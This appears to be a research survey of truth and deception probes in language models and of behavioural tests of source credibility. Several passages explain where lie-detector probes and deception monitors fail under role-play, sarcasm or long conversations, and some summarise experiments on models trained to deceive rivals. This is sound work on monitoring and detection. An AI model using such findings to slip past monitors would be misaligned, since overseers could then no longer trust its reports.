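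Narrower probes won't necessarily handle sarcasm better. The dishonest instruction for the overt-lie probe tells the model to state the opposite of the facts, which is also the rule of "wrong answers only". The researchers also trained control probes on harmless behaviour, including jokes and role-play, and these look more promising. Their scores clustered separately from those of the deception probes. A monitor could therefore compare a response's deception score with its joke score and raise an alarm only when deception is clearly the better match. The sarcastic answers about the Mona Lisa would be a good test of this method.

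## Truth probes tested under fiction, role-play and long conversations

"Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in Tolkien's novel, although it never happened. Readers easily keep these two judgements apart, and a model that answers questions has to do the same, or it will treat the events of a novel, a joke or a role-play as facts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes *factuality*, a statement's agreement with world knowledge, from *contextual truthfulness*, its agreement with the context, which may be fictional.

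Researchers usually look for a model's truth direction with plain sentences about cities or chemical elements. Factuality and contextual truthfulness coincide in such sentences, so a probe trained on them could have learned either one. To find out which, researchers have to test the probe where the two differ, for example inside a story or on the answers of a character who thinks the Earth is flat.

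### Earlier sentences move the probe

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed premises before a statement and measured how much the probe's score for the statement changed. They used Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and OLMo (7 billion), which are old and small by current standards. In one dataset, the premise describes a picture that the model can't see, such as four children playing in some water, and the probe scores the statement that the children are wet. This resembles a very short fiction, since only the context determines whether the statement is true.

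The probes' outputs changed with the context. On school science questions, a probe trained without premises gave statements an average probability of 0.50 when shown alone. The average rose to 0.78 after supporting premises and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones.

Irrelevant context influenced this probe about as much as the real premises did. Random characters in place of the premises moved it 1.04 times as far, and unrelated premises moved it 0.90 times as far. Training the probe on texts that included premises lowered these figures only to 0.52 and 0.58.

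The picture dataset also included prompts that called the description incorrect. One probe gave the implied statements an average score of 0.51 with no description, 0.90 when the prompt endorsed the description, and 0.81 when the prompt called it incorrect. Mentioning a scene therefore affected this probe much more than endorsing it. That would be a problem with satire or debunking articles, which mention claims the writer doesn't hold.

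Schouten and colleagues also shifted the larger Llama model's activations on the premises towards "false". The probe scores of statements those premises supported then fell by up to about ten percentage points. So the direction has some influence on how the model combines sentences, although they measured this with probe scores and not the model's answers.

### Fictional and invented statements

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested 21 open models on statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings. Each subject had four kinds of statement:

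- True: "The city of Surat is located in India."
- False: "The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic."
- Fictional: "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean."
- Invented: "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

Bikini Bottom comes from a popular cartoon, so it was probably in the models' training data. The researchers generated names like Norminsk and filtered out any that might also have appeared there.

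Their main measure is the *retraction rate*. It is the share of true statements that a model or probe accepted at first but no longer accepts after a change:

retraction rate = (accepted before, rejected after) / (accepted before)

Suppose a model accepts 80 of 100 true statements. After reading some fiction, it still accepts 60 of those 80. The retraction rate is 20/80, or 0.25.

For the probe version, Dies and colleagues trained a classifier to separate true statements from everything else. They then retrained it with the fictional or invented statements relabelled as true, and counted the true statements it stopped classifying as true. There were few, with median retraction rates below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medical treatments and 0.08 for word meanings.

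For the prompt version, they showed the model 100 fictional or invented statements without comment. They then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. The median retraction rates were much higher:

| Statements shown first | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, and true in their own story | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Invented, with spelling patterns of real statements | 0.51 | 0.49 |
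| Invented, with spelling patterns of fictional statements | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Retraining a probe doesn't change the model's activations, so the probe version could not have detected an effect of context on the model. Its low rates show only that a linear boundary can include fictional statements without excluding real ones. They are not evidence that the models' internal representation of truth stays stable while their answers change.

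The prompt rates are also ambiguous, because "neither true nor false" counts as a retraction. After 100 sentences about places that don't exist, a model may choose that option because it has reinterpreted the task, even if its view of Surat hasn't changed.

Dies and colleagues attribute the gap between fictional and invented statements to familiarity. A related explanation is that models may identify Bikini Bottom as fiction and not treat statements about it as factual claims, whereas they have no such clue for Norminsk. The study did not test this.

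Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared fictional truth with other kinds more directly. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write about 1,200 statements of each of four types: definitional, empirical, logical and fictional. Half were true. They took a fifth type, ethical statements, from an existing dataset. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. A probe trained on facts like the boiling point of water will therefore tend to score the sentence about Frodo as true.

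The direction such a probe finds doesn't separate "true in this story" from "true in the world". Familiar wording may explain part of this, since "Frodo" and "Mordor" must appear together on the web far more often than the pairings in the false statements. But the model also holds some information specific to fiction. Ying and colleagues removed the directions that several types of truth shared and trained new probes on what remained. Each new probe still separated true from false statements in its own domain but performed close to chance in the others.

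The probes did much worse on a game in which the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements break the rules of this game, so the researchers counted them as the lies. With this scoring, a probe that ignored the game would score near 0 and one that followed it would score near 1. Probes trained on the five types of truth scored about 0.55, so they did neither consistently. A probe trained on all the datasets together, including this one, did well on all of them.

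### A truth direction that reverses during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind followed a truth direction from turn to turn, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes/no questions, supplied each possible answer as if the model had given it, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". A linear probe φ then scored how factual each answer looked. The *margin score* adds up the differences between the factual answer a⁺ and the non-factual answer a⁻:

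margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

For example, the researchers count "No" as the factual answer to both "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

| | Score for "No" | Score for "Yes" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, before the conversation | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Qualia, before the conversation | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Sound, after the conversation | 2.5 | −2 | 4.5 |
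| Qualia, after the conversation | −1 | 2 | −3 |

The total margin falls from 7 to 1.5 but is still positive, even though the qualia question has reversed. Lampinen and colleagues therefore calculated separate margins for general questions and for questions about the subject of the conversation.

In a simple first test, the user announces that today is opposite day, and the script then has the model answer two questions wrongly. After these three turns, the margin on general science questions was negative. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as the game requires. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

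The probe may have learned to recognise appropriate answers, which in ordinary conversation are also the true ones. To rule this out, the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data and labelled the answers true or false according to the facts, so the new probe had to recognise true answers both in and outside the game.

They then replayed two scripted conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general questions roughly held in both, but the margin for questions about the conversation's own subject became negative. The model's answers changed accordingly:

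| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

Whether a model experiences qualia is open to dispute, so the chakras conversation is better evidence that a probe's classification of factual claims can reverse. Both conversations were scripts that Gemma had not written, but a live version of the consciousness conversation with Gemma gave a similar result. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

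Two further results suggest that the reversal depends on the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. When the researchers added a turn at the end of the chakras conversation in which the model reviews and criticises its earlier answers, the scores moved much of the way back, although the margin remained below zero.

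Openly framed fiction had a much weaker effect. The scores hardly moved after the model told, at the user's request, a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name, but still far less than after the conversation on the same theme. This weaker effect of fiction is the closest these experiments come to evidence that a model can represent "true in this story" separately from "true in the world".

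Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering the model with a direction, found at the token just before the answer, that predicts whether the answer should be "Yes". Adding this direction pushed the model towards "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but towards "No" after the chakras conversation. A developer who had tested the intervention only on short prompts, or even on one long conversation, could therefore get the opposite of the intended effect in another. The steering direction comes from a different position than the factuality probe, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the factuality direction when it answers.

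### What a model playing Darwin treats as true

If role-play can reverse a truth direction, a model playing a Victorian scientist might represent Victorian science as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with 15 personas: ten historical figures and five general types from various eras. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B.

For each persona, they wrote 240 false statements: 120 that the person would have accepted (*era-believed*) and 120 on matching topics that the person would have rejected (*era-false*). One era-believed statement for Darwin is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. If the model only became more credulous in character, both kinds should rise equally, but if it took on the persona's beliefs, the era-believed statements should rise more.

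The researchers created the personas in four ways. The simplest was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The others were adding up to 32 biographical questions and answers to the prompt, fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, and a longer procedure called Open Character Training. A written description of the character's voice and worldview guides this training, and the model also learns from descriptions of itself in character. For comparison, the researchers tested models with emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

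The probe learned from plain true and false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled its score s so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1:

calibrated score = (s − average for false) / (average for true − average for false)

If false statements average −2 and true ones 3, a statement at −1 has a calibrated score of 0.2. The *lift* is the change in this score after training. The researchers also had the model assert a false claim, then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they checked whether it relied on the claim when answering a related question.

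| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Lift | Defended the claim | Relied on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning changed how the models spoke far more than which statements their activations represented as true. The fine-tuned models identified themselves as the character 98.4% of the time, but they usually gave up the character's false beliefs after one mild objection, often while staying in character. They defended 64.9% of the true statements that the character would have accepted, so they weren't giving in to every challenge. Prompts and biographical examples also had little effect on the truth representation.

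In all 15 personas, however, both the system prompt and the fine-tuning gave era-believed statements some protection relative to era-false ones. The probe's score also weakly predicted behaviour. The model defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

The three lifts are not strictly comparable. The figure for emergent misalignment comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them, while the other two come from the personas' beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues also report +0.124 elsewhere as the gap between era-believed and era-false statements at layer 30, where their plain-text probe was no better than chance on chat-formatted text. At layer 56, where the probe worked, the gap was +0.201 after character training and −0.029 after persona fine-tuning. So the ordering of those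 two methods holds, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Character training also lowered the probe scores of modern truths that the person's era had rejected. The drop appeared with a probe retrained on the new model but not with the original probe. Consistent with the drop, the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before the training.

### Lie detectors and characters who deny the facts

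*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing probes still recognise a falsehood when the model is playing a character who believes it. The 15 personas include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Harry Potter wizard. The study uses 1,486 questions for which the persona's answer is the opposite of the true one, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. Three models answered each question once as a helpful assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses.

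The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says. By this definition, the flat-earther's answer is a lie even though the character is sincere. A probe therefore scores well if it tracks the assistant's beliefs rather than the character's. The researchers chose this definition for safety reasons, because a false answer misinforms the user in the same way whatever produced it.

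In the simplest version of the test, every true answer follows the assistant's prompt and every false one follows a persona's prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. The *shared-persona test* removes this shortcut by placing both answers after the persona's prompt. For example, the flat-earther's prompt is followed in one case by the answer that the Earth is flat and in the other by the answer that it is round.

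Three more tests each set truth against a possible confounder:

- *Likelihood.* True answers are usually the ones the model finds more probable. The researchers built a game that rewards wrong answers until the wrong answer became the more probable one.
- *Persona belief.* The prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and allows the reply to agree or disagree with Nora.
- *Compliance.* The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13) and a wrong one as [11].

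They tested eight probes from earlier work, together with a version of one of them adapted to chat. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal:

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
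| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Similar instructions, another method | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
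| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe shows why the shared persona matters. It fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it tended to rate the character's falsehoods as more honest than the truth. The same probe scored 0.991 when the researchers placed both answers after the assistant's prompt, so supplying answers that the model hadn't written in that context doesn't explain the drop.

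The new probe learned from simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and from their negations. It also learned from questions that the model is instructed to answer wrongly. For example, the model is told to answer "No" to everything and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers supplied both answers and labelled "Yes" as honest. The true answer in these examples is both disobedient and improbable, so a probe that tracked obedience or probability instead of truth would get them wrong.

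This probe's success on the likelihood and compliance tests is unsurprising, since its training data targeted those shortcuts. Its score of 0.976 in the shared-persona test is more impressive, because the training data contained no characters. The result shows that a linear probe can still read the assistant's version of the facts when the prompt casts the model as a flat-earther. On the two Gemma models, the new probe scored 0.900 and 0.988.

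The three confounders only partly explain the earlier failures. Three of the probes that did worst on compliance still scored between 0.82 and 0.91 with a shared persona, so the bracket test can't closely measure what goes wrong in that setting. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three confounder tests but scored 0.171 with a shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain.

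Fictional characters were the hardest for the new probe on all three models. Its lowest score was 0.693, for the British wizard on Gemma 3 27B with a shared persona. The researchers suggest that training data describe fictional worlds at such length that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one. This explanation would fit the transfer between fictional and empirical truth that Ying and colleagues found, but nobody has tested it.

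### Why the results seem to clash

A conversation about chakras reversed a truth probe, fine-tuning a model to be Darwin barely moved one, and another probe kept working under a flat-earther's prompt. The three studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues | Von Klinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the role | Several turns of conversation | Prompt, examples or fine-tuning | Short system prompt |
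| Speaker of the statement | The model | The user | The model |
| Where the probe reads | "Yes" or "No" | Last token of the statement | Marker that ends the model's turn |
| Subject | Topic of the conversation | Beliefs of the persona's era | Facts that the persona denies |
| Probe's training | General questions, with and without opposite day | Plain statements | Statements, negations and forced wrong answers |

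**Who makes the statement.** The speaker alone probably doesn't explain the small lifts in the historical personas. A user's claim that the aether exists doesn't commit the model to anything, whereas a claim in the model's own turn is part of its performance. But when Sturgeon and colleagues also scored the statements in the model's own turn, the results didn't change significantly. The scripted argument about consciousness suggests that the position the model is currently defending matters more.

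There is good evidence that a probe's performance depends on where it reads. Von Klinski and colleagues moved the reading point of the probe trained on plain statements from the end of the statement to the marker that closes the turn. Its score in the shared-persona test rose from 0.607 to 0.898.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes from layers 4 to 10 got sentences containing "not" almost exactly backwards, but those from the middle layers handled both kinds. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the chakras result, though, because Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal in every layer where they could read factuality reliably. Nobody has checked whether the reversal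 also appears at the end-of-turn marker.

Whether a truth direction appears stable can depend on which questions researchers ask. When Lampinen and colleagues tested one within a single conversation, it reversed only for questions about the conversation's subject. If they had tested only general facts, they would have concluded that the direction was stable.

How reliably the model answered the questions before the conversation may also matter. Gemma initially answered 99.0% of general questions correctly but only 77.8% of those about chakras. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly every time. Facts that a model gets right less reliably may be easier to reverse, but this is conjecture because no study has varied reliability while keeping the conversation the same.

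The evidence is strongest for the effect of the probe's training data. Adding the forced wrong answers to the chat-format probe's training raised its shared-persona score from 0.885 to about 0.98 and its compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. The chemical symbols in the new probe's data weren't responsible, because a version without them scored just as well.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how such a failure can arise without any loss of information. Gemma 2 9B was trained with rewards to tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and to tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these cases could be measuring either. With a rival, they are always opposites, so a probe that scores *a* for truth must score 1 − *a* for the expected answer.

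The ally-trained probe scored 0.006 for truth on the rival cases, and therefore 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of the improvement. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe might only be reading it back. In another version, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in deeper layers.

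This would explain the first opposite-day result well, since that probe was trained only on cases where the expected answer was true. It explains the later reversals less easily, because Lampinen and colleagues had by then added opposite-day examples to the training data, and the subject-specific questions still reversed, much as they did with the original probe. Training a probe to ignore one kind of inverted answer evidently doesn't make it reliable in every role.

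The wording of the prompt can also change the direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost perpendicular over many layers. A probe may still transfer between the two formats, because directions can differ mainly along dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity predicted only moderately well how a probe would transfer to other data, whereas a version that weights each dimension by its variation predicted transfer almost perfectly. However, when Poulis and colleagues applied the bare-statement probes to statements that followed the question, performance dropped sharply at some layers.

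Retraining a probe can also change its results. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 variants of a prompt that told it to deceive rivals. For one variant, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 on the rival cases, while a probe kept from a reference prompt scored 0.986. Both were perfect on the ally cases. Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their probes for each fine-tuned model, so some of the movement they measured could come from the probe rather than the model. They checked this for emergent misalignment, where the original probe gave equal or larger lifts.

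The reason a conversation and a system prompt have different effects remains untested. The chakras script has the model make one strange claim after another in its own voice, while the flat-earther's prompt is a single sentence. Length alone is probably not the cause, since 32 biographical questions and answers had little effect on the historical personas. But those answers were about the character's life and didn't assert the false beliefs. Perhaps a model has to state a claim, or something close to it, before its truth direction shifts to match.

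It is also unclear why the science-fiction stories had so little effect. The label "story" may have kept the model's representation of truth stable, or the effect may have been small because the model was narrating rather than playing a part. To separate these explanations, researchers could have the user request a short story that contains the chakras conversation word for word, with the model's lines given to a character, and run the new probe after each turn of both the original conversation and the story. If the scores reversed in the conversation but not in the story, the words themselves could not be the cause. A third version, in which the model plays the character in an openly labelled piece of theatre, would show whether the label is enough to prevent the reversal when the model plays a part.

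## Behavioural tests of how models weigh sources

A model that repeats The Onion's advice to eat rocks may have misjudged the source, or it may have judged the source correctly but not used that judgement in its answer. In the second case, teaching it more about publishers wouldn't help.

Behavioural tests use only what a model writes, so they also work on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't see. They can show whether a model acts on the quality of a source. If researchers also ask the model to rate the source, they can partly distinguish a model that misjudges the source from one that judges it correctly but doesn't act on that judgement. The tests can't show whether or where the model represents credibility internally, which takes the causal experiments in the next section.

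### Which web pages persuade a model

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested what influences a model's answer when web pages disagree. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes/no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find real passages on both sides. They then gave the model being tested one "yes" passage and one "no" passage and had it answer from those alone. A passage's *win rate* is the share of these trials in which the model gave that passage's answer. For example, if a passage is paired with five opposing passages, once in each order, and the model gives that passage's answer in seven of the ten trials, its win rate is 70%.

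The researchers then had a language model edit the "yes" passages. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral, both usual signs of good evidence, either left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Stating the text's relevance in an opening sentence that said it was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

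The five models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now obsolete. The passages came without web addresses, so the experiment tested how the models reacted to the text, not to the publisher. Ignoring the added references may not have been a mistake, since a language model wrote them and may have invented them, although nothing suggests that the models ignored them for that reason.

Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each passage was on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings were largely unrelated to the win rates. A model's stated assessment of evidence can therefore be a poor guide to how the model will use that evidence.

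### Fan fiction against an encyclopedia

In *The SMeL Test*, every document comes with a web address, and the prompt tells the model to evaluate its sources and discard the less trustworthy ones. The researchers distinguish three categories:

- *Trustworthy* sources, such as Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times, have editors who review factual claims.
- *Potentially trustworthy* sources, such as forums and blogs, often contain jokes, anecdotes and ideological misinformation.
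- *Objectively untrustworthy* sources are either fictional, such as fan fiction, or have no known author.

GPT-4o wrote documents about 600 invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of seven sources. Because the subjects were invented, no model could know the facts beforehand. In one example, a Britannica-style entry gives an agency's annual budget as $11 billion. In the fan-fiction version, a woman sorting her mail remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

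There are three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contains the answer, and the model should reply "I don't know". In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different answers, and the model should give the answer from the reliable one. In the third, the model writes a factual summary from two such documents and should leave out anything that only the unreliable one contains. The table gives the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one was Britannica.

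| Model | Fan fiction is the only source | The two sources disagree | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0% | 23.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.8% | 14.0% | 79.0% |
| o3-mini | 98.3% | 4.2% | 26.2% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 gave Britannica's figure 97% of the time when it conflicted with the one in the fan fiction story, so the model could evidently tell the sources apart. But when the story was the only source, o3 almost always answered from it. The prompt may partly explain this, because "less trustworthy" implies a comparison and there was only one relevant document, but a fictional character's memory is still not evidence about a federal budget.

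The four models at the bottom of the table, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did best when sources disagreed. Model size mattered less. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had an error rate of 24.2% on that task, about the same as the 27-billion-parameter version.

A model can judge a source correctly and still fail to use that judgement. In one reasoning trace, Gemini noted that fan fiction is creative writing and planned to use the document with caution, but its final summary mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story. The researchers describe this as a common kind of error, in which the model gradually stops taking its own warning into account.

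Document order also affected some models. When Wikipedia and Reddit disagreed, GPT-4o was about 22 percentage points less accurate if the Wikipedia document came first, while Llama 3.3 70B was about 19 points more accurate. An effect this large can easily hide a preference for the better source, so such tests have to vary the order.

Invented documents have exaggerated styles, which may make the sources easier to tell apart. So the researchers also paired 413 real Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, and inserted a contradictory detail into each pair, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. Gemini's error rate rose to 24.0%, from an average of 9.3% on the synthetic documents. Most of these errors were "I don't know" answers. When asked to explain them, Gemini usually answered that the Reuters article was more trustworthy but that the documents conflicted.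 It again failed to use a correct judgement, but this is much less harmful than repeating the unreliable site's version.

These models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well score better.

### Preferences for named outlets

Two newspapers differ much less from each other than an encyclopedia does from fan fiction. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested whether models favour particular publishers even when the content is the same. They used twelve models, most of them small (such as GPT-4.1-Nano and Llama-3.1-8B), from six developers.

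In the direct test, a model was asked which of two outlets it preferred. In the indirect test, it was given two articles with the same meaning under different outlets' names and asked which had higher journalistic standards. An outlet's score is the share of comparisons it won. A model that used only the content would choose each outlet about half the time.

Larger models, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, had strong preferences, while the smallest Llama and Qwen models had weak ones. Models with strong preferences largely agreed on the ranking. Khan and colleagues suggest that this agreement comes from web text shared across the models' training data. Later training also affects preferences, since two models built on the same Llama base had markedly different ones.

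Many of these preferences are sensible. In a version with research papers, models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% for papers on computer vision. It is also reasonable to favour a respected newspaper when the question is about journalistic standards, because the name is evidence of those standards. The indirect test shows that the name affects the choice, but it can't show that the effect is too large.

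A preference that changes with the label is harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the outlet was labelled with its name, but in 53% when it was labelled with its X handle and 51% with the address of its X page. The model apparently didn't connect the handle or the address with the organisation. Connecting a label with the wrong organisation could be more dangerous, because a malicious site could benefit from a trusted outlet's reputation by taking a similar name.

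The models' stated preferences again did not reliably predict their choices. Agreement between the direct and indirect rankings varied widely from model to model. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour sources with fewer followers on X, but in the indirect test it gave more weight to higher follower counts.

Khan and colleagues then tested models on real news. For each of 3,855 events, they gave models three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to pick one. Showing the outlets' names changed the choices substantially, as did swapping the names between articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and would pick an article with a right-leaning perspective if it carried such an outlet's name.

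An explicit instruction not to favour any source did little to reduce this preference and sometimes increased it. Poor instruction-following doesn't fully explain this, since telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price in a shopping task raised its choice of the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%. It may be easier for a model to consider a new factor than to ignore one it already associates with quality. Hiding the outlets' names would prevent the preference, but it would also remove useful evidence.

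### Measuring how far a source moves an answer

To judge whether a model's preference for a source is justified, researchers need an independent measure of the source's reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, built one into their benchmark, Learn2Discern. They chose 132 news sites with known popularity and with reliability scores that combine several existing ratings. Half the sites at each of three popularity levels were reliable and half were not.

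In each trial, the model answers a question that has a numerical answer. The researchers then tell it that one of the sites gave a particular answer and ask what it thinks now. The site's answer is the true value multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3. They ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models and calculated two quantities for each:

update = |first answer − second answer|

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

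*Source discernment* is the rank correlation between the update and the site's reliability. *Truth discernment* is the rank correlation between the update and the improvement. Both run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. A third measure, *correct defence*, is how often a model keeps a correct answer when given a false claim.

Ashkinaze and colleagues illustrate truth discernment with the number of countries in Africa, which is 54. The model first answers 50. One source then claims 53 and another claims 40:

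- For the claim of 53, the improvement is |50 − 54| − |53 − 54| = 4 − 1 = 3.
- For the claim of 40, the improvement is |50 − 54| − |40 − 54| = 4 − 14 = −10.

A model that weighs sources well should move further after the first claim. It does so if it moves from 50 to 52 after a claim of 53 and from 50 to 49 after a claim of 40, because the updates are then 2 and 1.

However, truth discernment depends partly on how far the claims are from the model's first answer. Suppose that another model always moves halfway towards the claim. It ends up at 51.5 and 45, so its updates are 1.5 and 5. It gave both claims the same weight but appears to have trusted the worse one more, because that claim was further from its first answer. Source discernment is less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers varied reliability independently of how false the claim was.

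| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. Newer and larger models were generally better at truth discernment and at defending correct answers, probably because they have more factual knowledge and can recognise an implausible number. They weren't consistently better at source discernment, where GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o.

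The questions ranged from trivia to national statistics, so differences in scale could have obscured the correlation. But the researchers also compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same size of error. Counting ties as half, the model moved further for the more reliable site in 51% or 52% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Popularity had a somewhat larger effect than reliability, with a correlation of 0.07 compared with 0.03. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learned to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. That is plausible, but the more important result is that both correlations were very small.

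The results were similar when the researchers told GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini in some trials that a web search had found the claim. They ran these trials because a model with only the user's word for what the site said would be right to ignore the site's reputation if it doubted the user.

### Misjudging a source or ignoring the judgement

To separate the two failures, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site's reliability before giving the second answer. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the actual reliability scores, so they were partly accurate, but many were wrong. The size of the models' updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings and only 0.089 with actual reliability, so the models used their ratings only in part.

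The 0.46 figure probably overstates how much models use such judgements in ordinary conversation, because the same prompt told them to update significantly for highly reliable sources and minimally for unreliable ones.

This prompt did improve source discernment. Asking a model to check whether its first answer was correct made it better at defending correct answers, and asking it to think step by step improved two measures related to truth. Describing the task as Bayesian updating also improved source discernment, but it made models change their answers too readily, so they abandoned more correct ones.

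Models barely distinguished reliable from unreliable sites in Learn2Discern, but o3 chose Britannica over fan fiction almost every time in *The SMeL Test*. Differences between the tests may explain this. In *The SMeL Test*, the model saw two whole documents side by side, in very different styles, with a warning about unreliable sources. In Learn2Discern's standard prompt, it saw a single claim, always from a news site, and no warning. Models may be better at choosing between two sources than at judging how far to trust a single source. That would also explain why o3 repeated the fan fiction when it had no alternative source. Researchers could test this by presenting the same claims from the same sites both singly and in pairs.

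### Does trust carry over from one subject to another?

A source can be reliable on one subject but not on another, which a single reliability score for each site can't show. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) compared how six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, treat scientific and spiritual testimony.

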